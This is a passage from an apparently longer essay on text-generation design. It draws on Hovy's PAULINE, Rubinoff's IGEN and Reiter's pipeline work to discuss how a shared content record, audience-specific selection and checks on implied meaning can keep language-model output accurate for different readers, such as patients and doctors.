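Hovy argued that an aim such as sounding friendly can't be a topic on a planner's list, because a program achieves it through many small choices throughout the text, such as which adjective or verb to use. A one-way pipeline gives the planner no information about which words will be available and gives the component that chooses the words no information about the aims. PAULINE therefore planned only the main topics in advance. When its wording component had several options, it chose the one that helped the aims it had served least so far. Hovy admitted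 that the program's methods were simplified and somewhat ad hoc.

Part of this objection is weaker today, because a developer can give a language model the aims along with the committed content. But the aims still affect which facts to include. Suppose a system has four facts about a baby in intensive care: the baby is receiving morphine, has temporary drops in heart rate, has a normal temperature, and is crying. A doctor deciding on treatment probably needs to know about the heart rate drops first. A parent who asks how the baby is doing may care more about the morphine and the crying.

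One reply is to separate finding the facts from selecting them. In the notation used earlier, where x is the question and source, a the audience and y the final text, let C be the full record and c the selection for one reader:

C ~ p(C | x), then c = select(C, a), then y ~ p(y | c, a)

Both readers' versions then draw on the same record, so the content step can't give them contradictory facts. But an omission can mislead, as in the teacher's reference. A parent who reads about the morphine and the crying but not the heart may assume the heart is fine. The selection step therefore has to account for what the reader would infer from an omission, as well as which facts the reader would want.

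Readers may also need different levels of interpretation. For an imaginary US primary election, Hovy's program could report the votes for Carter and Kennedy or write that Kennedy had narrowed Carter's lead. Hovy thought an expert needed only the votes, someone with little knowledge needed the interpretation, and an expert likely to resist the conclusion needed both. A checker that had only the vote totals would mark "narrowed Carter's lead" as unsupported, so the record needs to include any interpretation the renderer may use.

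### Writing the emphasis into the record

A developer can answer much of the objection by committing to more than the facts. For a patient, the drug-trial record could include these entries:

| Entry | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help the patient discuss the drug with a doctor |
| Emphasis | Give strokes and serious bleeding equal prominence |
| Scale | Use events per 100 people a year for both |
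| Confidence | Describe both as results of one trial lasting one year |
| Required warning | State the kidney exclusion before the results |
| Unwanted suggestion | Do not imply that bleeding ended the trial |

These instructions would rule out the cheerful version. A person can approve them before the model writes anything, and a checker can test most of them afterwards. The scale is easy to check, but equal prominence is more a matter of judgement.

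Extra entries help only if the content step gets them right. If extraction has dropped a condition, an instruction about emphasis won't restore it.

### Letting the renderer ask for changes

Some problems appear only when the renderer tries to write the text. The obvious solution is to let it send a request back. Rubinoff, in *Integrating Text Planning and Linguistic Choice Without Abandoning Modularity* (2000), describes a program called IGEN that worked roughly this way:

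1. The planner requests wording for a piece of information.
2. The language component offers several options and labels each with its effects, such as missing or extra information.
3. The planner rates the options by how well they serve its plan.

To report that John shot and killed someone, for example, the language component can offer "kill", labelled as missing the gun, or "shoot", labelled as missing the death. The planner can compare these options without any grammatical information. It lowers an option's rating if the option adds information that conflicts with an important part of the plan. Rubinoff could replace the language component with one for another language without changing the planner.

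IGEN could reorganise its plan when one phrase covered two items, but it couldn't revise the plan when none of the options was suitable. It was designed for conversation, so after a long enough delay it would accept any wording. A system that writes for patients should stop rather than use unsuitable wording.

A language model used as the renderer might send the content step a request such as "The three required claims do not fit in 30 words." The content step could then raise the limit or choose what to cut, which is safer than leaving that choice to the renderer. But the renderer won't report a false suggestion in its own wording if it doesn't detect it.

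A separate test could look for such suggestions by asking people who have read only the finished text questions such as "Why did the trial end?" and "Did the drug prevent more strokes than the number of bleeds it caused?" The correct answers are "It doesn't say" and "No, about the same number". An answer of "Because of the bleeding" would show that the text had suggested a false link, even though every atomic claim had passed. Models could answer the questions cheaply, but people would have to check that the models draw the same conclusions as human readers.

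Reiter, who defended the one-way pipeline on engineering grounds, left PAULINE out of his survey because it was a model of how people use language. But he thought a few feedback loops to the first planner might be enough to explain how people correct themselves while speaking. He roughly estimated that these would add only about two interfaces to a pipeline.

Reiter also suggested avoiding risky wording where a misunderstanding would matter. For example, the French pronouns "le" and "la" both become "l'" before a vowel, which can hide what they refer to, so Reiter suggested avoiding pronouns in such cases. By the same logic, a renderer could use words like "because" and "so" only where the record links the two claims.

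### When the record becomes the text

That rule is more practical than listing every unwanted suggestion. Five claims form 10 pairs, and 30 claims form 435, and any pair could suggest a false link when the renderer puts its two claims together. But the rule can't prevent suggestions that come from the order of the claims or from an adjective.

A developer could keep adding instructions until the record fixed the order of the claims, the connecting words, the hedges and the adjectives, leaving the renderer little to do except apply the grammar. But each reader would then need a separate record, and checking ten records would take about as long as checking ten finished texts. One careful review would no longer protect every version, which is the main advantage of a shared record.

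It seems better for the shared record to hold only what should be the same for everyone, such as the rates, their scale, the confidence and the links between claims. A short brief for each audience can add the purpose, the selection of facts and the required warnings. The renderer can choose the rest of the wording, and someone should check what the result implies as well as its facts.

For a few sentences, it may be right to store the exact wording in the record. A doctor could approve the wording of the kidney warning for each audience, and the system could insert it unchanged. The renderer would still write the sentences around it, so the check would need to catch any that play down the warning.
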